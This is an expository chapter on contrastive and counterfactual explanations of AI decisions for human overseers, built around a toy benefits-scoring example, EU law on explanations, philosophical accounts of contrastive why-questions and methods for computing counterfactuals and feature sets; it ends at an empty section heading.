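# Contrastive and Corrective Explanations of AI Decisions for Human Overseers

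## What overseers need from an explanation

AI systems sort benefit claims, grade exams and rank loan applicants, and institutions often appoint a person to oversee them. This overseer accepts or overrides the system's decisions, investigates them when something looks wrong, and sometimes has to get the system repaired. Most overseers did not build the system and cannot tell from its code why it made a decision. They depend on explanations, which are statements about why the system decided as it did, usually produced by separate software. Explainable AI, the research field that develops this software, has produced many methods, but researchers agree much less on what those methods should deliver. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, remark that lawyers, regulators, engineers and philosophers all call for explainable AI, but very few of them check what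 the others mean by it.

Explanations are only one part of oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes the oversight of a running system as monitoring plus intervention. It adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk ("epistemic access"), control over her own conduct (which exhaustion can weaken, for instance) and the intention to do the job properly. An explanation mainly provides knowledge, so a caseworker who understands a decision perfectly but has no authority to reverse it still cannot oversee it effectively.

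### One claim, four tasks

In a hypothetical benefits office, a scoring system sorts claims by checking each one for four features and adding up points.

| Feature of the claim | Points |
|---|---|
| A: recent address change | 2 |
| B: income mismatch (the form and the tax records disagree) | 3 |
| C: late form | 1 |
| D: foreign bank account | 0 |

The office approves claims that total 0–2 points, requests documents for those that total 3–4, and opens a fraud review for those that total 5–6. One claim has all four features, so it scores 6 and goes to fraud review. Real systems are rarely this easy to understand, but in a toy example a reader can compare any explanation with the full rule and see what the explanation leaves out.

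Suppose the caseworker cannot see the table and is told only that the claim went to fraud review because of the recent address change and the income mismatch. This explanation is true, and those two features alone add up to 5 points. Whether it is good enough depends on what she has to do with it.

The explanation is useful to the overseer if she has to accept or override this one decision, because it gives her two facts to check. If the "address change" turns out to be a clerk correcting a misspelt street name, for example, the claim should have scored 4, and she has a reason to overrule the fraud review.

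The same sentence is not enough if she has to predict the next decision. The next claim has an address change and a late form, but no income mismatch. It will score 3, so the office will request documents. She can't know this, because nobody has told her that late forms count or what the thresholds are.

To find the cause of a failure, a caseworker also needs a trace of where the input values came from. Suppose fraud reviews double in a month because a new data feed delivers yearly incomes where the system expects monthly ones, so honest claimants show a mismatch. The one-sentence explanation would present the mismatch as a fact about the claimant. Even the complete table of points would not help, because the system assigns the points correctly and the error is in the income data it receives.

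Repair is the most demanding of the four. A manager who reads that the income mismatch carried the most weight might propose cutting it from 3 points to 2 to get the claim out of fraud review. The claim would then score 5 and stay in fraud review, but a claim with only an income mismatch would fall from 3 points to 2, and the office would approve it without asking for documents. To repair a system, an overseer has to know how a change will affect all the other decisions, which an explanation of one decision does not show.

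More information alone does not make an explanation useful to an overseer. A complete list of a neural network's parameters would in principle determine every prediction, but no caseworker could use it to decide a claim.

There is some evidence that overseers themselves notice these differences. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked the work of an AI grader. The participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look where they expected errors, based on what they understood of the grader's strengths and weaknesses, or to concentrate on borderline cases. One of their main requests was for more insight into the grader's abilities and decision process. They therefore wanted knowledge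 that belongs to prediction, such as where the system tends to go wrong, to help them decide whether to accept or override its grades. Four workshops can show what overseers ask for, but controlled experiments are needed to test whether getting it improves their oversight.

### The basic terms

The explanandum is what a person wants explained, and the explanans is the set of statements that explain it. In the benefits office, the explanandum might be "this claim went to fraud review", and the explanans might be the sentence about the address change and the income mismatch.

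Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, insists on settling what is to be explained before arguing about explanations, because researchers use the word "explanation" for two projects. Local methods explain a single prediction, while global methods try to explain the trained model's entire function from inputs to outputs. A caseworker who has to approve or reverse one claim can often manage with a local explanation. She is more likely to need a global one if she has to predict the model's behaviour or repair it. Investigations of failures tend to begin between the two, with a pattern across cases, such as a month of odd fraud reviews.

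A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the decision, without changing the system. Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast this with transparency, where a person can follow the model's inner workings. The scoring table is transparent, but large neural networks generally are not, and their overseers mostly get post-hoc explanations.

A common way to produce explanations is to fit a surrogate model, a simpler model that people can read and that imitates the original. If the original model computes *f(x)* for an input *x*, the surrogate *M* should satisfy *M(x) ≈ f(x)*. For the benefits system, a decent surrogate checks for an income mismatch and a recent address change. If there is no income mismatch, it approves the case. If there is a mismatch, it opens a fraud review if the address has changed recently and requests documents if it hasn't.

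Fidelity measures how often a surrogate or an explanation reproduces the system's outputs. Four features that are each present or absent give 16 possible claims, and the two-question surrogate matches the system on 14 of them, a fidelity of 87.5%. The other two claims combine an address change and a late form with no income mismatch, one with the foreign account and one without. The surrogate approves both, while the real system requests documents. Fidelity could be far lower on the claims that actually arrive if people who move house also tend to send their forms in late.

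Explaining an AI system with a surrogate model involves some loss of accuracy. Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, argues that such explanations "must be wrong", since a surrogate that matched the original everywhere would make the original unnecessary. Philosophers disagree about whether a strictly false statement can still explain, but the practical point holds either way. Mittelstadt and colleagues hold that a person can rely on an approximation only if she knows where it is accurate, where it is inaccurate and where nobody has checked. Trained professionals who know this can use a surrogate to work out how the system will behave and how it might fail. A lay reader who takes the surrogate for a description of how the system works may be misled.

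Faithfulness, unlike fidelity, is how accurately an explanation states what the system used to reach its output. An explanation can have perfect fidelity without being faithful. Suppose that in the office's past files, the claimants with a foreign bank account are exactly the claimants with a recent address change. A surrogate that gives 2 points for the foreign account and none for the address change would reproduce every past decision, but it would be wrong about what the system used, because the real system ignores foreign accounts. A caseworker who trusted the surrogate would check the wrong fact, and an investigator would wrongly accuse the system of penalising people with accounts abroad. Writers often use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" interchangeably (Rudin does so in the passage that Páez quotes), so it helps to check which property an author has measured.

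A self-explanation is a language model's written account of why it gave an output. If the benefits office replaced its scoring table with a language model and asked it for reasons, the model might write that the income mismatch was the deciding factor. That explanation is itself an output of the model, and it may be fluent and plausible whether or not the mismatch affected the decision, so its faithfulness needs a separate check.

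Many post-hoc explanations are feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its influence on one output. The two best-known methods are LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), and SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017). LIME varies the input slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model around that one case. The weights of the linear model are the explanation. SHAP divides the output among the features using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Measured against a claim with no features, SHAP would split the claim's score of 6 into 2, 3, 1 and 0. These numbers describe the score, but they do not show that the claim would still have gone to fraud review without the late form.

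### Explaining, justifying and describing the world

An overseer who asks "Why did this claim go to fraud review?" may want to know how the system reached its decision, which the six points explain. She may also want a justification for treating someone who has just moved house as more likely to commit fraud, and the six points have no bearing on that. A perfectly faithful explanation can describe an indefensible rule. Revealing such rules is one of the main uses of an explanation for an overseer, because she can object to a rule only once she knows what it is.

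The question can also be about the claimant, such as why her income differs from the tax records or whether she cheated. The system's score doesn't settle either question. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) draw this distinction in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, cautioning that the smallest change that flips a classifier's output may not reflect the causal facts the classifier is meant to capture. For example, if a claimant's score falls when the address change is removed, that doesn't show that people who don't move are more honest.

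In their example, a bank turns down a woman's loan application. When she asks why, the bank replies that she earns €50,000 a year and would have got the loan if she earned €100,000. This is a counterfactual, a statement of what the system would have decided had the input been different. It may well be true, but it may also be true that a man earning €50,000 would have got the loan. If so, the bank has picked, from several true explanations, the one that hides the bias.

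### The puzzle behind the question

Asher and colleagues start from the reason people ask for explanations. Someone who asks "why was I turned down?" did not expect to be turned down. Either she believed too little to predict the outcome, or she believed something false, for instance that €50,000 was enough. She now has to revise her beliefs but does not know which ones, a problem Asher and colleagues call her conundrum. An adequate explanation resolves it. They also require fairness, which means the explanation must expose any bias that might injure the person who asked, and the bank's reply does not meet this requirement.

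On this view, the quality of an explanation depends on who receives it. Three caseworkers might be puzzled by the same fraud review for different reasons. One thought an income mismatch leads at most to a request for documents, so she needs to know that the address change added 2 more points. Another suspects that the foreign bank account triggered the review, so he needs to know that the account scores 0. The third expected the office to approve the claim outright, so she wants to know why it was reviewed rather than approved. No single explanation would suit all three, so an explainer has to estimate what the other person believes. Asher and colleagues therefore model explanation as a game between the two.

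The account also explains why partial explanations are often good enough. A logically complete explanation may be too long for anyone to take in or require too much computation. A counterfactual leaves most of the conditions unstated, but it is enough if it supplies the belief the overseer is missing.

This standard fits a disappointed applicant better than an overseer. The applicant asks because the result surprised her, but an overseer is also responsible for wrong decisions that look entirely normal and don't puzzle her. A caseworker who already assumes that people who move often are up to something will find the fraud review natural and ask nothing. An explanation for overseers should therefore resolve the puzzle if there is one, and should always supply what the task requires, including facts the overseer did not think to ask for.

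### What European law asks

European Union law treats the overseer and the affected person separately. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is the central text for overseers. The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the version in force since 27 July 2026. Providers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they run. The overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. The article requires these abilities but doesn't prescribe a form of explanation. It covers accepting or overriding outputs and spotting failures fairly well, but contains little about repair.

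These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws of Annex I. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If such a system is meant for public authorities, its provider and the authority must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so a benefits office with an older system could have until then.

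Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets a person affected by a decision demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if an organisation bases the decision on the output of an Annex III system (critical infrastructure excepted), and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The amending regulation did not change this article, and the Act's general starting date remains 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027, and the regulation contains no provision for how Article 86 should work in between.

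An older right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the credit agency sent her information that made her credit look very good. The Court held that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a bare mathematical formula or a description of every processing step is not enough.

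In paragraph 62 of the ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union wrote that the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the woman how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This leaves the national court to decide whether a counterfactual is a sufficient explanation for profiling of this sort. The formal answer at the end of the ruling does not mention variations, and the Court's press release uses equally cautious wording, that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

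The surrounding paragraphs also limit what a counterfactual could achieve alone, because they require that the person be able to understand which of her data the system used. If a claimant is told only that the office would have requested documents had her address not changed, she does not learn that her income mismatch also counted, so this explanation would probably fall short. An account of what each feature contributed would have a better chance. If it is established that the real score differs from the flattering one, the credit agency must explain how the real score came about, which means the Court asked for faithfulness in the sense used above.

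## Asking why this decision rather than that one

Suppose a claimant learns that the office would have requested documents if her address had not changed. She now knows why her claim went to fraud review rather than to a document check, but not why the office didn't simply approve it. Philosophers call a question of the form "why P rather than Q?" contrastive. P, the fact, is what happened, and Q, the foil, is the alternative the person asks about.

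People often leave the foil unspoken, so they may get an answer to a different question. *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) retells an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A journalist supposedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all.

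### The parts of the question

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, analyses a why-question as a triple, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the topic, X is the contrast class (a set of alternatives that includes the topic), and R is the relevance relation, which determines which sorts of reason are relevant. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". The question presupposes that P is true, that everything else in X is false, and that at least one relevant reason is true.

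In the benefits example, the topic is that the claim went to fraud review. The contrast class might pair fraud review with a request for documents or with approval, or it might contain all three. The relevance relation changes with the overseer's task. A caseworker deciding one claim wants to know which features the system scored, but an investigator looking into a surge of fraud reviews wants to know what events led to a wrong input. Even if both ask about the same topic and foil, "the new data feed delivers yearly incomes" is a good answer for the investigator.

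Van Fraassen lets context determine the relevance relation. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon object that unless he restricts this relation, anything can explain anything. For overseers, the restriction must be that a reason counts only if the system used it or if it helped produce something the system used. Otherwise, an office could offer any true remark about the claimant as an explanation.

Lewis says in *Causal Explanation* that a good answer cites a part of the fact's causal history that would not have been in the foil's history, had the foil happened instead. For example, he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, because Monash University invited him. He also went because he liked visiting places where he had good friends, but that would equally have been a cause of a trip to Oxford.

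Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, shows that Lewis's test is too easy to satisfy. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation would still have caused the trip to Melbourne and would not have caused a trip to Oxford, so it would pass the test, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton's Difference Condition, which Miller quotes from a 1990 paper, requires an actual difference, namely a cause of P together with "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q". The Monash invitation therefore explains the choice only if Oxford did not invite him.

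The condition also explains how two people can give different but correct explanations of the same event. In Lipton's example, an Indian peasant blames a famine on the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not stocking food. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why the famine struck India rather than other countries, provided those countries had reserves.

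### One case or two

Lipton also asks why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a late complication of syphilis. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, that explains the difference. But both men could have developed paresis, whereas a claim can't go both to fraud review and straight to approval.

Miller therefore separates two questions. He calls "Why P rather than Q?" a counterfactual question, about one case and an alternative that did not happen, and "Why P here but Q there?" a bi-factual question, about two cases that both happened.

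Asking why a claim got one decision rather than another can have a different answer from asking why a different claim was treated differently. Suppose a second claim has an address change, a late form and a foreign account, but no income mismatch. It scores 3, so the office requests documents. Only the income mismatch explains why the first claim went to fraud review and this one to a document check, because both claimants had changed address. If the caseworker asks about the first claim alone, the address change is also a good answer, since without it the claim would have scored 4. Comparing two cases holds constant everything they share, including similarities the questioner doesn't know about. Lipton calls this effect "fixing".

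Two-case questions are useful in investigations. For example, a caseworker may notice that the same claimant passed in March but went to fraud review in April, though nothing in her life had changed. Miller's definition covers both changes in the input and changes in the system. It also covers asking why two different cases got the same result. He cites a study of intensive-care clinicians, some of whom wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but different diagnoses. In 2021 he knew of no work in explainable AI that answered such questions.

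The comparison has to be fair. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* describes a "contrast of parallels", in which the same generalisation accounts for both outcomes, as the link between syphilis and paresis does for Smith and Jones. A difference between two cases also need not have caused their different outcomes. Van Fraassen discusses a university that admitted a lower share of women than of men because women tended to apply to departments that rejected more applicants. Each department admitted women and men at about the same rate. Someone who cites sex to explain why a woman was rejected and a man admitted would be citing a real difference, but the one that mattered was the department each applied to.

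### Miller's definitions

Miller defines both questions precisely using a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that compute some of the variables from others. Anyone with the model can change a variable's value and work out what would have followed. Miller takes his definition of an actual cause from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, an actual cause is a minimal set of facts such that, if they had been different and other facts had stayed the same, the event would not have happened.

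The answer to a one-case question is then a pair ⟨*X = x*, *X = y*⟩. The first half gives the values that some variables *X* really had, and the second half gives the values that would have gone with the foil. The pair has to meet five conditions:

1. *X = x* is at least part of an actual cause of P.
2. Q did not happen.
3. *X = y* is at least part of a cause of Q in some hypothetical situation that the model allows.
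4. The two halves have no value in common.
5. No larger set of variables meets conditions 1 to 4.

Condition 4 is Lipton's Difference Condition. In a two-case question, condition 3 refers to the second case, where Q actually happened, so nobody has to construct a hypothetical one.

Condition 3 also fills a gap that Lipton admits in his account. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer in which to check that this cause was absent. With an AI model, one can compute what would have happened in the comparison case.

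Miller's running example is a toy classifier of insects and spiders. It labels an image as a bee if the animal has six legs, five eyes, compound eyes, a stinger and four wings. A fly has the same legs and eyes but no stinger and only two wings. The answer to "Why bee rather than fly?" is therefore the stinger and the four wings. The six legs are an actual cause of the label "bee", but they are not part of the answer because a fly has six legs too.

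### Two foils for one claim

The benefits claim has all four features and 6 points. The caseworker can ask about two foils. For each one, the table gives the smallest changes (those that involve the fewest features) that would have led to that decision.

| Foil | Smallest change | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents | Remove A (address change) | 4 |
| Request documents | Remove B (income mismatch) | 3 |
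| Approve | Remove A and B | 1 |
| Approve | Remove B and C (late form) | 2 |

Removing A and C leaves 3 points, which is not enough for approval, so the income mismatch is part of every answer to "why not approve?". If the caseworker is wondering whether a document check would be enough, she needs to find an error in either the address change or the mismatch. If she wants to approve the claim, she should check the mismatch first, because if it is genuine, no other correction will lead to approval. Both explanations of the same decision are correct.

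These smallest changes match a formulation Miller takes from Lipton, in which explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P on the assumption that one of the two had to happen. If fraud review and approval are the only possible outcomes, removing B alone is ruled out, because 3 points would lead to a document request. That leaves {A, B} and {B, C} as the smallest changes.

Miller argues that this formulation agrees with his five conditions, but the two give different results in the benefits office. Condition 1 admits only features that belong to an actual cause of the fraud review. The late form is not part of any such cause, because A and B reach 5 points without it. The five conditions therefore exclude the late form even when the foil is approval, although removing it together with the mismatch would have got the claim approved. The smallest changes are more useful to an overseer who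 wants to know what would have led to the foil.

Miller also distinguishes a contrastive cause from a contrastive explanation, which leaves out what the person already knows. Read narrowly, this would leave the caseworker with very little, because she can already see from the claim that the address changed but doesn't know the rule. Miller's most general definition allows for this by adding a statement about the model itself. A useful answer would be that an address change adds 2 points and that fraud review starts at 5.

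### Causes, counterfactuals and justifications

A contrastive explanation is much shorter than a list of causes because it leaves out those that would also have been present in the foil, the alternative being compared. Lewis describes a car crash whose causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. These have their own causes, and the full history eventually includes the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a hiring decision. The candidate's application is one cause of her being hired, but she would also have had to apply to be rejected, so it doesn't explain why she was hired rather than rejected. If the foil is hiring another applicant with the same degree, the explanation leaves out the degree too.

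Lipton points out that contrastive explanations are useful for repairs. Suppose a car belches black smoke and its owner receives a complete causal explanation of the smoke. Many of the causes are also causes of the car's normal running, so removing one may only stop the engine. The owner would do better to ask why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

A counterfactual can be true without explaining any contrast, as in "If the form had been on time, the claim would still have gone to fraud review." Miller complains that most methods for answering "why not?" questions produce counterfactuals without stating the difference between fact and foil. He concedes that this step may be trivial for an algorithm. He thinks it is crucial for the people who have to understand the decision, but says that this needs more research.

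A contrastive explanation doesn't justify the decision either, even if it names exactly the feature that made the difference.

### The objection that contrast is nothing new

In 1988 the philosopher Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?". If so, an explainer need only explain P in the ordinary way and point out that P ruled out Q. David-Hillel Ruben had published a related view the year before, which, as Miller reports it, treats a contrastive explanation as a conjunction of the histories of the two events. If contrastive questions can be reduced to ordinary ones, overseers need good explanations of decisions but no special contrastive kind.

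Lipton replies that "Why P rather than Q?" and "Why P and not Q?" have different answers. A full explanation of "P and not Q" has to explain both P and the absence of Q, but a person can explain why P happened rather than Q without knowing most of the causes. Miller illustrates this with the insect classifier. Someone who knows only that the animal has four wings can't say why the system called it a bee, but can say why it chose bee rather than fly.

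Lipton adds that Temple's account fails when both events could have happened, since Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones's. It also fails when only one could have. If Johnson won a race because he took steroids, that explains why he won rather than Christie, who took none, but not why he won rather than another runner who also took them. Temple's account wrongly implies that an explanation that works for one ruled-out alternative works for all of them.

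The benefits claim example supports Lipton's view. Temple's method explains both foils the same way. A and B add up to 5 points, which sends the claim to fraud review, and a claim in fraud review can't also be approved or sent for a document check. Yet if the caseworker finds that the address change was a clerical error, the right outcome becomes a document check, not approval.

The objection still has some force. Anyone with the whole scoring table can work out every contrast from it, so a contrastive explanation adds no information to a complete ordinary one. Its value is in selecting the information that bears on the contrast, which helps a little with a table of four rows and a lot with a neural network. Lipton also admits that his account is too simple as it stands. In real life there is seldom only one causal difference between fact and foil, and he doesn't say what an explanation should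 cite when there are several.

### Do overseers need contrast?

The usual argument for contrastive explanations is that people who ask why something happened have an alternative in mind, called the foil. Naming the foil narrows the answer to something they can use and keeps them from reading it as an answer about a different alternative. By this argument, a person who has to act on a system's decision needs an explanation that states the foil.

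The claim that people ask contrastive questions has the broadest support. Miller drew it from his earlier survey of more than 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and he cites two studies in which users of automated systems wanted answers to "why not?" questions or information about contrast cases. The early medical expert system MYCIN let its users ask why it had not done something. But people typically ask these questions when something surprises them, and not every wrong decision surprises the overseer. Some questions also involve no comparison between outcomes, such as when an auditor asks what the system generally does with late forms.

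Lipton gives the best argument that a foil narrows the answer. Asking why something happened is partly asking what would have been different beforehand if it had not happened, and usually far too many things could have been. Johnson could lose a race in countless ways, but fewer of them involve losing to Christie. But how much the answer narrows depends on the foil. For the benefits claim, "rather than request documents" leads to an answer with one feature, while "rather than approve" leads to two alternative pairs of features that together include every feature that scores points. A short answer also leaves out most of the rule, which matters for prediction and repair.

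An explanation is easy to misread when nobody states the foil. Jacovi and colleagues note that people tend to read explanations contrastively even then, and that the foil they assume may not be the one the explanation fits. A caseworker who hears only "because the address changed" may assume the foil is approval. She corrects the address, expects the office to approve the claim, and sees it request documents instead. Adding "rather than requesting documents" would have prevented that mistake. But she could still think that only correcting the address would have made the difference, when correcting the income mismatch would have had the same effect. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, therefore wants explanations to make clear whether a person has to remove one barrier, two or all of them.

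The argument therefore works well for an overseer accepting or overriding one decision and for an investigator who can compare two cases, but it is weaker for prediction and repair. Even for a single decision, "needs" is too strong if the whole rule is short enough to read.

### Who chooses the foil

An overseer who can type in her own foil, the alternative she wants the decision compared with, gets an answer to the question she has in mind. More often, the system or its designers choose the foil for her. They may set a default, such as the second most likely output, or try to predict what she expected. Zana Buçinca and colleagues, for example, estimate the choice a person would probably have made alone.

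If the system guesses the wrong foil, the caseworker may check the wrong evidence. Suppose she expected a document request, but the system assumes she expected approval and replies that the office would have approved the claim if not for the mismatch and the late form. She checks the postmark, finds that the form was on time after all, and concludes that a document check is enough. But the corrected claim still scores 5 and stays in fraud review. If the system states its foil, she can see that it answered a different question and ask again. This is one reason Mittelstadt and colleagues want explanations to be interactive as well as contrastive. If the outcome she expected was never possible, the system should say so.

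Even when the overseer's foil is guessed correctly, the explanation can omit a factor she should know about. In the benefits office, only claims with both an address change and an income mismatch reach 5 points, so the smallest change that turns such a claim into a document request is always a change to one of those two features. A caseworker could read an explanation of every fraud review for a year, each with the foil "rather than request documents", and never learn that late forms count. If seriously ill people tend to submit forms late, she would miss the part of the rule most open to objection.

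Jacovi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real language model. The model read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Such models are known to take a shortcut, tending to answer "follows" when all the important words of the second sentence also appear in the first. The researchers erased the information about shared words from the model's internal representation and measured how far its preference for "follows" over each alternative fell, on a scale from −1 to 1. The preference fell by 0.433 against "neither" but only 0.006 against "contradicts". An overseer who asked only why the model chose "follows" rather than "contradicts" would have seen almost no sign of the shortcut.

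An institution with something to hide can exploit this. McDonnell imagines a lender whose system rejects an applicant because her employment contract is too short, but would have rejected her anyway because of her ethnicity. If the lender tells her only that her contract is too short, it conceals the second ground. McDonnell suggests asking why the system rejected her rather than accepted her. A longer contract would not have led to acceptance, so a correct answer must mention her ethnicity. But the lender could instead compare her with an accepted applicant who differs from her in both respects. It could then truthfully cite the difference in contracts and leave out ethnicity.

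When only a few decisions are possible, the simplest safeguard is to explain the actual decision against each alternative and list all the smallest changes, since a system that reported only {A, B} for approval would again leave out the late form. Explaining every alternative becomes impractical when there are many possible outputs. An overseer can then start from a feature that worries her and ask which foils it made a difference against, as Jacovi and colleagues also do. If she asked about the late form, the answer would be approval.

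## Ways to compute a contrastive explanation

A caseworker who has the scoring table can find the smallest changes to a claim with a few sums. Most AI systems use far more than four features and have no such table, so software has to find the difference between fact and foil. Researchers have built several kinds of methods for this, which differ in how much access to the system they need and how far an overseer can rely on the results.

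### Searching for the nearest different input

The best-known method searches for a counterfactual. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, start with a trained model *f*, an input *x* that the model has already decided, and a target output *y′*, which represents the foil. They then look for a new input *x′* that solves this problem:

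min over *x′*, max over *λ*: *λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² is the squared gap between the model's output for the new input and the target, so it is zero when the new input produces the foil. *d*(*x*, *x′*) measures how far the new input is from the original, and *λ* sets how much the gap counts relative to that distance. If *λ* is small, the solution that minimizes the sum barely changes the input and misses the target. The program therefore solves for *x′*, then raises *λ* and solves again until the output is close enough to *y′*.

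This method adjusts the data and keeps the neural network's weights fixed, whereas training does the opposite. The same optimisation software can do both.

The answer depends heavily on the distance function. Wachter and colleagues suggest taking the absolute change in each feature, dividing it by the feature's median absolute deviation (a measure of how much the feature usually varies), and adding up the results:

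*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

Because of the division, a change to a feature counts for less if that feature varies a lot from person to person. Adding absolute changes rather than squared ones favours solutions that alter only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

They compared distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. They asked what would have to be different for a student to get an average prediction. For one black student with a below-average prediction, the search gave these answers:

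| Distance | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original data) | 3.3 | 28.0 | black |
| Squared changes | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared changes, scaled by spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

Measuring distance by plain squared changes works badly here. For another student, it produced a grade average of −1.6. The search also assigned values such as −0.3 to race, which the data code as 0 or 1. The researchers fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the result closer to the original data.

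A single decision has many counterfactuals, partly because there are different ways to measure distance and partly because the search can get stuck in a local minimum, a solution that is better than everything near it but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. They also suggest offering people several counterfactuals rather than one. Counterfactuals can also tie for closest. If the distance is the number of features changed, removing the address change and removing the income mismatch are both one step away from a document request, and a search that stops at one answer will return whichever it finds first.

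Running *x′* through the model and getting the foil shows only that this input would have led to a different decision. It doesn't show that *x′* is the nearest such input, or which other features matter. In the law school test, the same network made all the predictions, but the counterfactuals changed race for black students and not for white students. So a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race didn't matter.

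The method also treats features as independent. In a model of diabetes risk, for example, it could change a woman's number of pregnancies without changing her age. Wachter and colleagues defend this for one important use, checking the data for mistakes. A typing error in one field doesn't alter the others, so the assumption does little harm when a caseworker is looking for errors in a claim. It is more of a problem for a claimant who wants to know what to change in her life.

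Images raise another difficulty, because changes too small for a person to see can flip a classifier's label. Researchers usually study these changes, called adversarial perturbations, as attacks. They are also counterfactuals, but an overseer can learn almost nothing from them.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) still uses the basic definition of a counterfactual as the closest input that changes the model's output.

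### Listing every set of features that matters

Logic-based methods return sets of features instead of an example, and they prove that the sets are correct. They translate the model into logical constraints, and a solver determines whether any possible input satisfies them. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) works with two kinds of set, which the literature calls abductive and contrastive explanations, or more plainly, guaranteeing sets and altering sets.

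A guaranteeing set is a group of features that, held at their actual values, force the decision whatever the other features are. An altering set is a group of features that can change the decision if they take other values while everything else stays the same. Both have to be minimal, which means that no feature in the set is superfluous. (Another set may still be shorter.)

In the benefits claim, the only guaranteeing set is {A, B}, because the address change and the income mismatch add up to 5 points whatever else is on the form. The altering sets are {A} and {B}, the two smallest changes that lead to a document request. The late form is in none of these sets.

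*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) presents a theorem that the guaranteeing sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the altering sets, and vice versa, so each collection determines the other. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection. For example, a set that hits both {A} and {B} must contain both features, so the minimal hitting set is {A, B}.

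A guaranteeing set must share at least one feature with every altering set. If it shared none with some altering set, all the features in that altering set would be free to change, and changing them could alter the decision. Conversely, if a set shares a feature with every altering set, the features outside it don't contain a complete altering set, so no change to them can alter the decision. A feature therefore belongs to some guaranteeing set if and only if it belongs to some altering set, and an overseer with a complete list of either kind of set knows every feature that bears on the decision in this sense.

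The definition of an altering set is also easy to adapt to a particular foil. If the foil is approval, the altering sets are again the smallest changes, {A, B} and {B, C}. Their minimal hitting sets are {B} and {A, C}, each of which guarantees that the claim will not be approved. The mismatch alone is worth 3 points, as are the address change and the late form together. The set {A, C} is a useful warning to the caseworker that the office will still ask for documents even if she shows that the mismatch was an error.

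An altering set lists the features to change but not their new values. That makes no difference when every feature is either present or absent. If one of the features were the claimant's income in euros, the caseworker would learn from the set that some other income would change the decision, but she would need a counterfactual search to find out which income.

The proofs cover every possible input, including combinations of features that never occur in practice, so a guaranteeing set may contain a feature needed only to rule out an impossible claim. The proofs can also take a lot of computation. Computing a minimum hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice, and that finding the altering sets first and deriving the shortest guaranteeing set from them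 is often faster than searching for that set directly.

Contrastive explanations are easier to compute for decision trees. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that a program can list all the altering sets for a decision in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the tree and the number of features. An office that uses a tree could therefore give its caseworkers the complete list with every decision. Language models with billions of weights are far too large for this approach.

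### Weighing the evidence for one decision against another

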